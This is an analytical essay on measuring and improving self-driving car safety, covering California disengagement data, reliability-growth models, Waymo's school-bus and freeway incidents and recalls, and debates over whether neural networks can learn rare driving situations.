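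A more likely explanation is that the driving changed. Waymo drove more than 2.3 million test miles in 2021, nearly four times the previous year's total, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. The company was preparing its San Francisco service at the time. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Cruise, had estimated in 2017 that a minute of testing in that city was worth about an hour in the suburbs. Vogt had an interest in saying so, because Cruise tested in San Francisco while Waymo mostly drove in Silicon Valley, but few people would dispute that a minute of testing is worth more in the city.

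Developers also deliberately test in difficult places. In its report on the 2018 figures, Waymo (2019) said that it sought out such places, and that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing" because each one exposed a problem to solve. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the test miles a poor sample of the miles customers will travel. The distribution of recorded failures changes whenever the test plan does, so premise 1 fails within the data even if the roads stay the same.

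The permit system adds to this. Once a company trusts its cars on certain streets, it can remove the safety driver and move those miles to driverless testing or commercial service. The average then increasingly reflects miles where the company still wants a person at the wheel, so it can show little improvement even as the cars get better. Waymo's flat record since 2020 would therefore be unsurprising whether its correction loop were working well or had slowed down.

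Nuro's miles per disengagement fell more steeply than Waymo's, from 5,034 in 2020 to 646 in 2025, and it recorded too many disengagements for chance to explain the drop from 2024. Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a new vehicle or service area could produce the same figures. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes a ballot measure backed by Uber, presents the decline as proof that the technology isn't ready, and it may be right.

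The companies have made most of these objections themselves. Waymo welcomed the 2018 figures as a sign that its cars were "getting better", but after the 2020 figures came out, it said that its tests covered so many vehicles, software platforms and aims that the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". Its own average was still rising at the time, so it was not making excuses for a bad year. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but that others came across as "disingenuous" because companies explained so little about each event.

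### Fitting models to the record

Several groups of statisticians and engineers have looked beyond yearly averages in the reports. Banerjee and colleagues analyzed the first 26 months of reports, which covered 144 cars from 12 manufacturers, 5,328 disengagements and 1.1 million miles. They plotted each car's disengagements per mile against its manufacturer's cumulative mileage, both on logarithmic scales, and found a correlation of −0.87.

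The strong correlation between more miles driven and lower disengagement rates is weak evidence of learning, because the analysis pools all the manufacturers, and Waymo had both the lowest rate and more than 90% of the miles. The correlation could arise because the best company drove the most, even if no company had improved. Changes within companies are better evidence. Waymo's median rate per car fell nearly eightfold over three calendar years, and the makers with the worst rates tended to improve most over the same number of miles. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these makers were picking "low-hanging fruit", which is what one would expect if common types of failure are fixed first. They concluded that every manufacturer, including Waymo, was still in a "burn-in" phase, with no sign of the rate approaching zero.

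Other researchers have used reliability-growth models, which software engineers developed to forecast how often a program will fail as people debug it. Each model assumes a shape for the failure curve, and the analyst fits two or three parameters to the failures so far. Merkel (2018) used least squares to fit such models to California's aggregated disengagement counts for 2015 to 2017, and the paper's title says they "predict autonomous vehicle disengagement events".

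From December 2017, companies had to report the date of each disengagement, which allowed more detailed analysis. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox, with 479 disengagements in 4.3 million miles. Its model calculates the expected number of disengagements for a car on a given day by multiplying the car's mileage that day by an underlying rate. This rate changes over time and is the same for all of a company's cars.

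They tried three standard models for the disengagement rate. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the total number of disengagements for a car driven steadily keeps growing without limit. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, the total levels off, as if the list of failures were finite. Knowing which model is right would help show whether new types of failure eventually stop appearing.

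For Waymo, the Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto models performed almost equally well. Hong and colleagues compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, so a lower score is better. Gompertz scored 2,769.70 and Musa–Okumoto 2,769.78, a gap of 0.08. Analysts normally treat a gap of less than about two points as negligible. A flexible curve with no assumed shape scored 13 points lower than either, which suggests that Waymo's disengagement rate changed in ways that no simple law of decay captures.

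Results differed for the other companies. Cruise's data favored a ceiling by about four points. Pony.ai's rate fell from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1, but all the disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6 per thousand miles for two years, but by 2025 it was nearly 40 times lower, so the flat period did not mean that Zoox had reached a limit.

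Later reports also provide a test of the Gompertz curve, which scored best for Waymo among the three standard shapes. Extended to 2025, the curve predicts about two disengagements in the 3.3 million miles Waymo drove with safety drivers that year, but Waymo reported 174. Hong and colleagues did not make this forecast, and the cars, software and cities had all changed by then. However, a developer has to account for such changes when predicting when the supervisor can leave.

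Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object to using such forecasts in safety decisions, even when the conditions stay the same. They had fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and found them useful for planning future tests, especially after correcting each model for its past errors. But a downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the version about to go on the road is always the newest one. If that update made the car much worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failures arrived surprisingly early.

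### Failures that nobody noticed

All these analyses take the list of events as given. Premise 2, that the loop detects the failures, depends on whether any are missing from it, and during testing the main detector is the test driver. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) counted about 39,000 disengagements in the reports for 2019 to 2022, 77% of them started by the test driver. At Waymo, the system started about half of the disengagements in the first two reports but only 21 of the 212 in 2023. The record now depends more on the driver's judgment and less on the car detecting its own faults.

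Zhao and colleagues note that some drivers take over needlessly because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. They also note that sometimes neither the car nor the driver detects a danger, and only luck prevents harm. Developers can deal with the needless takeovers by replaying each one in a simulator, as Waymo does. They can't find the missed failures this way, because nobody marked when they happened.

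Drivers may also miss a larger share of mistakes as the car improves. A driver who has watched a car handle 10,000 miles well is likely to pay less attention and to let it continue when unsure whether to intervene. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that growing trust could reduce disengagements even if the system had not changed. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 5,000 miles and the driver catches 80% of them, so the record shows one disengagement every 6,250 miles. If the car improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles but the driver now catches only 60%, the record shows one disengagement every 16,667 miles. The published figure has improved 2.7 times, although the distance between mistakes has only doubled.

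The evidence that drivers become less attentive as testing continues is weak. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers took longer to react as cumulative mileage grew, but the correlation was only 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times. Reaction times also exist only for disengagements that happened, so they don't directly measure how many failures drivers missed.

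Publishing the rates may also have distorted them. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that the metric creates an "odd incentive" for drivers, who may hesitate to switch the system on in difficult situations because they feel pressure to keep the numbers good. If they leave it off, no disengagement is recorded and the system gets no correction to learn from.

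A developer can notice more in its own correction loop than the public record contains, by using programs such as Waymo's Critic or by checking uneventful driving. But disengagement counts don't include what either method finds, so outsiders can't use those counts to test premise 2.

### What is known about Tesla

Tesla's official disengagement record is almost empty. In the reporting year that ended in November 2016, it tested five cars for 550 miles and reported 182 disengagements, or one every three miles. In April 2019 it reported a single 12-mile drive around its headquarters, with no disengagements. The version of Full Self-Driving that customers use is a level 2 system, so California never required reports on the billions of miles owners have driven with it. Tesla's driverless taxis operate in Texas and Florida, where California's rules don't apply.

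The remaining source is the logs that some owners keep and pool online. These have all the weaknesses of the California reports and several more. The owners are volunteers, and they may be more likely to record a trip that was frightening or perfect. Each owner decides what counts as a critical intervention. Many also switch the system off before junctions where they know their car struggles, which keeps the most informative failures out of the log without recording an intervention. The first estimates for a new software version are based on few miles, driven by the keenest users.

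Such logs might show a tenfold difference between two versions if the same people drove the same routes with both. They can't show whether a car fails once in 10,000 miles or once in 100,000, and even one failure in 100,000 miles would be far too many for a car without a supervisor. Tesla could estimate the failure rate much better because its cars can record when the driver takes over, but those records would still miss failures that drivers didn't notice.

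### What replaces the disengagement reports

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which end the disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report three other kinds of event, along with total mileage:

- *System failures*, in which a malfunction stops the automated system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over.
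- *Immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away.
- *Hard braking* in tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must lose at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.

This is a better basis for judging premise 2 for two reasons. First, instruments can measure hard braking without anyone deciding whether a takeover was necessary. Second, the rules on immobilizations and system failures also cover commercial service, which now accounts for most of Waymo's driving. Until now, according to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two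 minutes or more. Waymo would not have had to include these stops in a disengagement report if the cars were in commercial service.

Since January 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, but according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how the police could check that this has happened.

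However, the new rules may exclude the kind of failure that is most important for the correction loop to catch. If the safety driver had needed only gentle braking to stop the test car that misread the construction worker's stop sign, the event would have been a disengagement under the old definition. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, since the software ran normally but made a poor decision. Because the car didn't brake hard or get stuck, the event might not appear in any public report.

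## Fixes that fail and conditions that keep changing

Public records of takeovers rarely show what happens to a failure after engineers fix it. The estimates so far have assumed that every fix works permanently (premise 3) and that the roads never change (premise 1). If some fixes fail, the correction loop takes longer but can still bring the failure rate arbitrarily close to zero. If new types of failure keep arising, the rate levels off above zero, though possibly low enough for people to accept.

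### When a fix works only some of the time

Suppose that each time a failure type shows up, engineers attempt a fix that works with probability c. If it doesn't work, the type stays in the system until it next shows up, and they try again. Type i then survives n encounters with probability (1 − c·pᵢ)^n, which gives:

expected failure rate after n encounters = Σ pᵢ(1 − c·pᵢ)^n

This is almost exactly what a loop with perfect fixes would achieve after c·n encounters. The sum still tends to zero, but if half of all fixes fail, the fleet needs twice as many encounters to reach any given failure rate. With a tail exponent β of 2, reducing failures to 1% takes about 9,600 encounters instead of 4,800, and each further tenfold reduction still takes 100 times the data.

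Failed fixes matter least when the tail is heaviest. If each type of failure is half as likely as the last, a fleet whose fixes fail half the time will fail twice as often as a fleet with perfect fixes after the same number of encounters. With a heavier tail, at β = 2, it fails about 1.4 times as often, and at β = 1.25, where the tail is heavier still, only 1.15 times. This is because most of the remaining failures in a heavy tail are of types that the fleet has never met, so engineers have not yet tried to fix them.

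In the model, a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but for some types every attempt may fail, for instance because the car's sensors can't pick up a certain object from far enough away. If such types make up 2% of encounters, the failure rate never falls below 2% of its original level. A developer can't tell from one failed fix whether a type can be fixed, but its return after three or four attempts suggests that it can't.

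### When new failure types keep arising

Suppose v new failure types arise each year because the roads, cars or software change. The loop removes types at a yearly rate of k times the current stock S, so with k = 2 a type lasts six months on average.

change in the stock per year = v − k·S

Arrivals and removals balance when S = v/k. With 12 new types a year and k = 2, the stock settles at six. A fleet that starts with 100 types has about 19 left after one year and eight after two, then stays near six. After two years, the engineers might well expect to finish soon. A few years later, they might decide that the method had stopped working, although they would still be removing 12 types a year. Doubling k would halve the stock to three, but no finite k would bring it to zero.

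Fixes can also introduce faults, which add to v. If one fix in four creates a new failure type, the stock settles at eight instead of six. If each fix created one new type on average, the stock would grow without limit.

A stock of failure types that never reaches zero may still be harmless. Six types that each occur once in a billion miles together cause a failure about once in 167 million miles. The danger depends on how often each new type occurs and how long it lasts.

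### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Austin Independent School District in Texas put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who don't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide whether to mail the owner a citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district could therefore count illegal passes by Waymo's cars without relying on Waymo to report them.

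Austin ISD's cameras caught Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between the first day of school, August 19, 2025, and November 14 (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all.

According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. This type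 of failure did not exist before the update, so it is an example of a correction loop adding to v.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. Media coverage of the Atlanta case led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that there had very likely been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

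Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On October 30, its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17. On November 20, lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, wrote in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 passes had come after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. One car had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

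Those five passes suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early. They don't prove that the fix failed, because all 19 took place by November 14, when some cars had not yet received the update.

Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, also asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In early December, Waymo announced a recall but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The recall changed nothing in the 3,067 vehicles it covered, because all of them had received the new software by November 17.

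Around the same time, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo staff brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

### The wrong answer on January 12

At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a question to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped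 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board.

The camera footage would show another Waymo car stopping for a bus and then passing it, but the cause was different. In the fault that Waymo had repaired, the software moved the car because the car was supposedly blocking the bus. On January 12 the car stayed put until a person gave it the wrong answer, which no repair to the earlier fault could have prevented. Waymo might need to show its agents a better view of the bus, train them differently, or have the software ignore an agent's "No" when it detects flashing lights.

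A log with one heading for "passed a school bus" would therefore make the November fix look worse than it was. Some passes may also have had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its filing, while Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by the same date. But Waymo may not yet have matched the other passes to citations.

The January case also shows a problem with human correction, which assumes that the human is right. The car was right to hesitate, but the person gave it the wrong answer. If a developer trained on such answers without checking them, the next version would learn to drive past school buses.

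### Did the fixes work?

The table compares the number of passes in Austin before and after the November update. The last row includes a pass on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*), and is correct only if there were no others in that period.

| Period | Passes | Weeks | Passes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
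| November 17, 2025 to January 14, 2026 | 5 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| January 15 to March 25, 2026 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The fall to 0.6 passes a week looks larger than it was because school buses don't run during the holidays. The rate was 0.9 passes per school week, excluding about three weeks for Thanksgiving and the winter break. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded about eight passes in the remaining weeks, and there would have been a nearly one in five chance of five or fewer. So in mid-January, the district had good reason to doubt that much had changed. Education Week (2026) gives that month's total as 23 instead of 24, which makes little difference.

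If the count is complete, the later fall is much too large to be chance. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citations since March. The passes became much rarer over several months, but continued for at least four months after Waymo finished installing the fix that was supposed to end them. This pattern is about what one would expect from a series of imperfect fixes.

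These figures are passes per week. Calculating the failure rate would also require the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus, which is missing. If Waymo's service in Austin was growing, its cars met more buses each week and the software improved more than the table suggests. It might have improved less if Waymo had started routing its cars away from buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Neither NHTSA nor Waymo seems to have published the answer.

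Without that number, outsiders can't check the comparison with human drivers either. The district now records a little over 7,000 passes a year by all vehicles, or roughly 190 per school week. At 1.5 passes a week, Waymo's cars would have matched the average driver if they made up about one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, or about one in 210 at 0.9 passes a week. Human drivers are evidently a low standard for comparison, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were not Waymo's.

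In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, most of the known passes came before then. NHTSA's count includes other cities, and its definition covers passing a bus whose arm has only begun to extend. The total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so it's impossible to tell whether the rate rose or people started looking harder. NHTSA has closed its original investigation in favor of the query and has not found that the fix failed. The NTSB's investigation is also still open.

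### A correction that seems to have worked

Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports a better result. In 2022, about 90% of its cars' requests for remote assistance were for help getting around unusual static obstacles. By March 2026, the share was about 6%. Motional credited better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. It gave these figures in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which appears in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the same file as Interiano (2026).

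A failure's share of requests can fall without its rate falling. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles and ten about everything else. A 6% share would then mean that obstacle requests fell to 0.6 if the other requests stayed at ten, or to about six if the others rose to 100. For obstacle requests to have stayed at 90, the other requests would have had to rise 141-fold. So this kind of failure almost certainly became much rarer, but the total number of requests per mile might have gone up or down. Motional didn't give that total. Markey had asked the companies how often their vehicles called for help, and in the same file Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, treated the number as confidential.

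Failures involving obstacles may also have been easier to fix than those involving school buses. One new ability, such as changing lanes to get around an obstacle, works for a skip, a fallen branch or a badly parked van. Obstacle failures were common, so engineers had plenty of examples. The car also reported each one by requesting help, whereas a car that drives past a school bus because of a software fault detects no problem and so doesn't request help.

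Motional also says that path plans its staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data". The correction loop is then working as intended, provided the staff are more reliable than the agent in Novi was.

### New places, new failures

The school-bus fault came from a software change, but Waymo has also been expanding into new cities. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reported that Waymo operated in six cities at the start of 2026 and planned to add about 14 more that year. By November it served 15 metropolitan areas. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting unexpected situations they had no script for.

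In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one drove into a flooded roadway (McLaughlin, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones*). In Austin, federal investigators have looked at cars that drove past lowered railroad crossing arms and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus.

Waymo's most persistent trouble has been on freeways, where it began offering public rides in the San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix areas in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did so on April 19, and Waymo restricted its driving the next day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo limited freeway driving again. In June it recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. Nobody was hurt. These incidents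 make up all 13 cases in ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), though the recall cited "at least" 13.

It happened again in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to get past police officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing "recurring incursions" that had continued despite Waymo's corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later that month, Waymo issued another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

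The 16 cars that failed in construction zones may represent far fewer than 16 independent failures. All the cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too, and five or seven can make the same mistake within a day. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't. The recurrence is harder to excuse, because construction zones are common on freeways and the failures came back in a second region a month after the first restrictions and again some months after the recall. Either the repairs failed, or the failures are of several types that look like one, such as missed ramp signs, gaps between cones and lanes closed in some other way.

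Waymo describes two of these faults in similar ways. Its cars passed school buses because the software gave priority to keeping out of the bus's way. They entered construction zones partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In both cases, a sensible rule overrode another one. Fixing a failure by adding a rule can create new failures, because the new rule can conflict with any existing one. The number of possible conflicts therefore grows faster than the number of rules.

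Moving to new cities is only one source of change, and it can end. Suppose a company enters five cities a year, each adding four failure types, and other changes add six more types a year. Then v is 26, and with k = 2 the stock settles at 13. If the company stops expanding, the stock falls to three, all from changes the company doesn't control, such as new kinds of vehicle, altered road layouts, and people who learn how robotaxis behave and act differently around them. Electric scooters, for example, were rare on American streets until about 2018 and then appeared in large numbers within months.

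The cars also change, and new sensors or a new vehicle shape can remove old types of failure and introduce others. St-Pierre reports that NHTSA's school-bus query is limited to Waymo's fifth-generation system and covers nearly three quarters of the fleet.

### How total failures can rise while the rate falls

In July 2025, Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week, and School Transportation News expected it to reach a million by the end of 2026. If it does, the total number of failures will rise even if each ride becomes safer, unless failures per ride fall by at least three quarters.

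In the model of arriving failure types, a new type has to cause at least one failure on the road before engineers know about it, unless they find it in simulation. It then keeps causing failures while they work on the fix. The school-bus fault took eight weeks to repair, from the first known event on September 22 to the last car's update on November 17.

Suppose ten new types of problem arise each year, each causes a failure once in 10 million miles, and every fix works but takes two months. Waymo's cars were driving about 100 million miles a year in late 2025. At that mileage, each type would cause one failure when it is discovered and about 1.7 more before it is fixed, for a total of 27 failures a year, or one every 3.8 million miles. If the fleet drove five times as far each year, each type would cause about 8.3 failures between discovery and fix. The total would rise to 93 a year, about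 three and a half times as many, but the cars would fail once every 5.4 million miles, a rate about 30% lower per mile.

A fivefold increase is plausible. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 vehicles. But the calculation assumes that v stays at ten. If expansion into new cities also doubled the number of new types each year, there would be 187 failures, or one every 2.7 million miles, which is more often than before.

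Even with v constant, expanding the fleet can't bring the failure rate below a certain level, which in this example is one failure in 6 million miles. A larger fleet discovers each new type of failure sooner, but more of its cars run into it during the two months of repair. The limit would fall only if repairs took less time, each type occurred less often, fewer new types appeared, or the cars avoided the situation that causes a failure until the repair was ready.

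### Restricting where the cars may drive

Developers usually respond to failures they can't yet prevent by narrowing the operating domain and widening it again in steps. Waymo starts in a new area with closed-course trials, then tests on public roads in phases. When a failure appears later, it can withdraw its cars from places where that failure might recur, as it did with construction zones in April and freeways in May. After California's order in November, it took its cars off freeways in every market, though the order applied only in that state (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

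Restrictions can be very effective because they work before anyone has found a repair. In the example with 500 million miles a year, keeping the cars away from wherever each new type of failure could recur, as soon as it is discovered, would reduce the total from 93 failures to ten, or one every 50 million miles. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because it requires the developer to recognize the failure at once and know exactly where it could happen again.

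The costs depend on how precisely the developer can draw the boundary. School buses stop for a minute or two in places that change through the morning, so the Austin school district asked Waymo to remove all its cars for about eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. This was the simplest boundary the district could enforce. Waymo would have lost much of its business there to prevent its cars from illegally passing a stopped bus once or twice a week, and it refused. Whether the refusal was reasonable depends largely on how dangerous each pass was and how many passes human drivers would have made instead.

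The freeway restriction has a similar drawback. Waymo had operated on freeways in five of its 13 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips across those areas now take longer, and some will no longer be worth offering. The reported failures involved construction closures and, in one case, a police traffic break. Either can appear on almost any stretch of freeway, and the software could not always handle them, so Waymo stopped using all freeways to avoid a few situations. California's restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

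A restriction also cuts off data that engineers could use to correct the system. A driverless fleet kept off freeways collects no more driverless data on freeway construction zones, so engineers have to rely on simulation, staged closures and whatever supervised testing the regulator allows. If they let the fleet back onto freeways after a year, the signs and cone layouts may have changed, and some of the failures they find will be new.

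Restrictions complicate any claim that the failure rate is falling, because a developer can reach almost any rate by making the operating domain small enough. A car that only circles an empty parking lot in dry weather may never fail. The Bay Area's robotaxis will probably enter fewer construction zones this winter than last spring, but that would not be evidence that the software has learned to recognize them.

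## Whether a learning system can handle failures it was never shown

Under a power law, failures decline slowly because each type has to occur before engineers can fix it. A system that behaved correctly in situations it had never encountered would not have this limit. Neural networks already do this to some extent, or they would fail on every street missing from their training data. This ability to generalize is the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, because failures that look unrelated in a log may share a cause, and one correction or one better network could then remove many that nobody has seen.

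### How much one fix can cover

Suppose one repair removes a family of m kinds of surprise, all about equally common. The fleet meets some member of the family m times as often as it meets any single kind, so engineers find the problem m times sooner, as if the loop had m times as much data. In Koopman's scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise, families of 1,000 would leave only 100 families to fix. This is the same as his other, easier scenario, where each nine takes a thousandth as much driving.

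Families of a fixed size help less under a power law, because they don't change the exponent. With β at 2, families of 1,000 cut the failure rate about 32-fold, but the next nine still takes 100 times the data. The failure rate can fall faster than the power law only if the families grow as the failures get rarer. That could happen if the system learned a principle as broad as "don't drive into anything you can't identify".

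Some evidence suggests that driving networks generalize in this way. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto into 23 types of scenario. They trained a network without two of the types, steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting in a queue to turn, and then tested it on those two. After training on 50,000 recorded examples, the network planned worse paths for the missing types than for similar types it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap narrowed sharply, and the network did better on the highway obstacles than on some scenarios from its training data. It had apparently combined two things it had seen separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

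The test covers only two scenario types missing from the training data, and that data contained the elements of both. It also measured how closely the network's planned path matched a human driver's, which is a weak guide to whether the car would have crashed. Still, the network improved on the missing types when it was trained on more data about other scenarios, and a learner that only memorized would not have.

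### When a combination changes the meaning

Koopman replies that unusual combinations of ordinary things keep producing new types of failure. A thousand ordinary objects, actions and conditions can form about 166 million sets of three. But a network that handles each of them correctly will probably handle most of the sets, as Li Auto's network handled obstacles on highways.

His construction worker is an exception, because understanding a person, a pole and a stop sign separately isn't enough to tell what they mean when the person is holding the pole. If only one set in 10,000 has a meaning of its own, there are still more than 16,000 exceptions.

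A person who has never seen a hand-held stop sign can usually work out what it means from knowing what construction workers do. A network that had learned enough about the world from text and images might do the same, so whether a situation is an exception depends partly on what the system already knows. The dispute is therefore about how many exceptions remain for a system with a given amount of knowledge. Counting combinations can't settle it, because the count includes those the system would handle without trouble.

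### Mobileye's argument that common scenes drown out rare ones

Some people who build these systems think networks learn rare cases even more slowly than a memorizing learner would. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make this argument for Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology and is developing self-driving cars.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, takes one example or a small batch at a time and shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In many common scenes, a driver could reasonably do either of two things, such as changing lanes or staying in the same one. Suppose the network already gives each option a probability of 50%, which is the best possible answer. Each recording still shows only one of the two, so training on it pushes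 the weights toward that option. These pushes cancel on average but not exactly, and after T examples they have added up to a random drift proportional to √T.

A rare scene with probability p appears about pT times, and each time it pushes the weights in the same, useful direction. If the network's input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push falls along that direction. This gives:

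signal-to-noise ratio = pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the scene only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes around 1/(d·p²) examples. If d is 10,000 and the scene makes up one example in a million, the network needs about 100 million examples, about 100 of which show the scene. If the scene makes up one example in 100 million, the network has to see it about 10,000 times. A learner that memorizes would need to see the scene once in either case.

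For a power law, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that error falls like T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). This exponent is half that of the memorizing learner, so the factor by which the data must grow for each additional nine is squared. With β at 2, each additional nine takes 10,000 times the data instead of 100 times. With β at 1.25, it takes 10 billion times instead of 100,000 times.

### Checking the premises

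The mathematical example behind this result is a network with one hidden layer, trained by plain SGD, which is much simpler than a driving system. Ninety percent of its training examples are variations of one common scene whose correct label is decided by a coin toss. Driving resembles this in that most of it is routine and a driver often has several acceptable choices.

Each rare example, however, has a single correct label that can be chosen at random, independently of the others. Learning one rare example therefore can't help with the next, which rules out the generalization that the optimists are counting on. The construction can show that rare cases are hard to learn when they are unrelated, but not whether those on the road are unrelated.

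The noise may also fade. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a set of weights that solves the problem, in which the neurons for rare examples switch off when the common scene appears. A neuron of this type that is off isn't updated by the example, so the random drift can affect it only before training reaches that solution. They don't work out how long this takes, and they only conjecture that deeper networks do worse. Large networks are also seldom trained with plain SGD. Waymo's scaling study, described below, used AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and reduced the step size as training went on.

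Blaming "fundamental information-theoretic limits" for the slow progress goes too far. A learner that memorized the same examples would learn each rare one the first time it appeared, so the data contains the information. The limit comes from the training method, and a better method might remove it.

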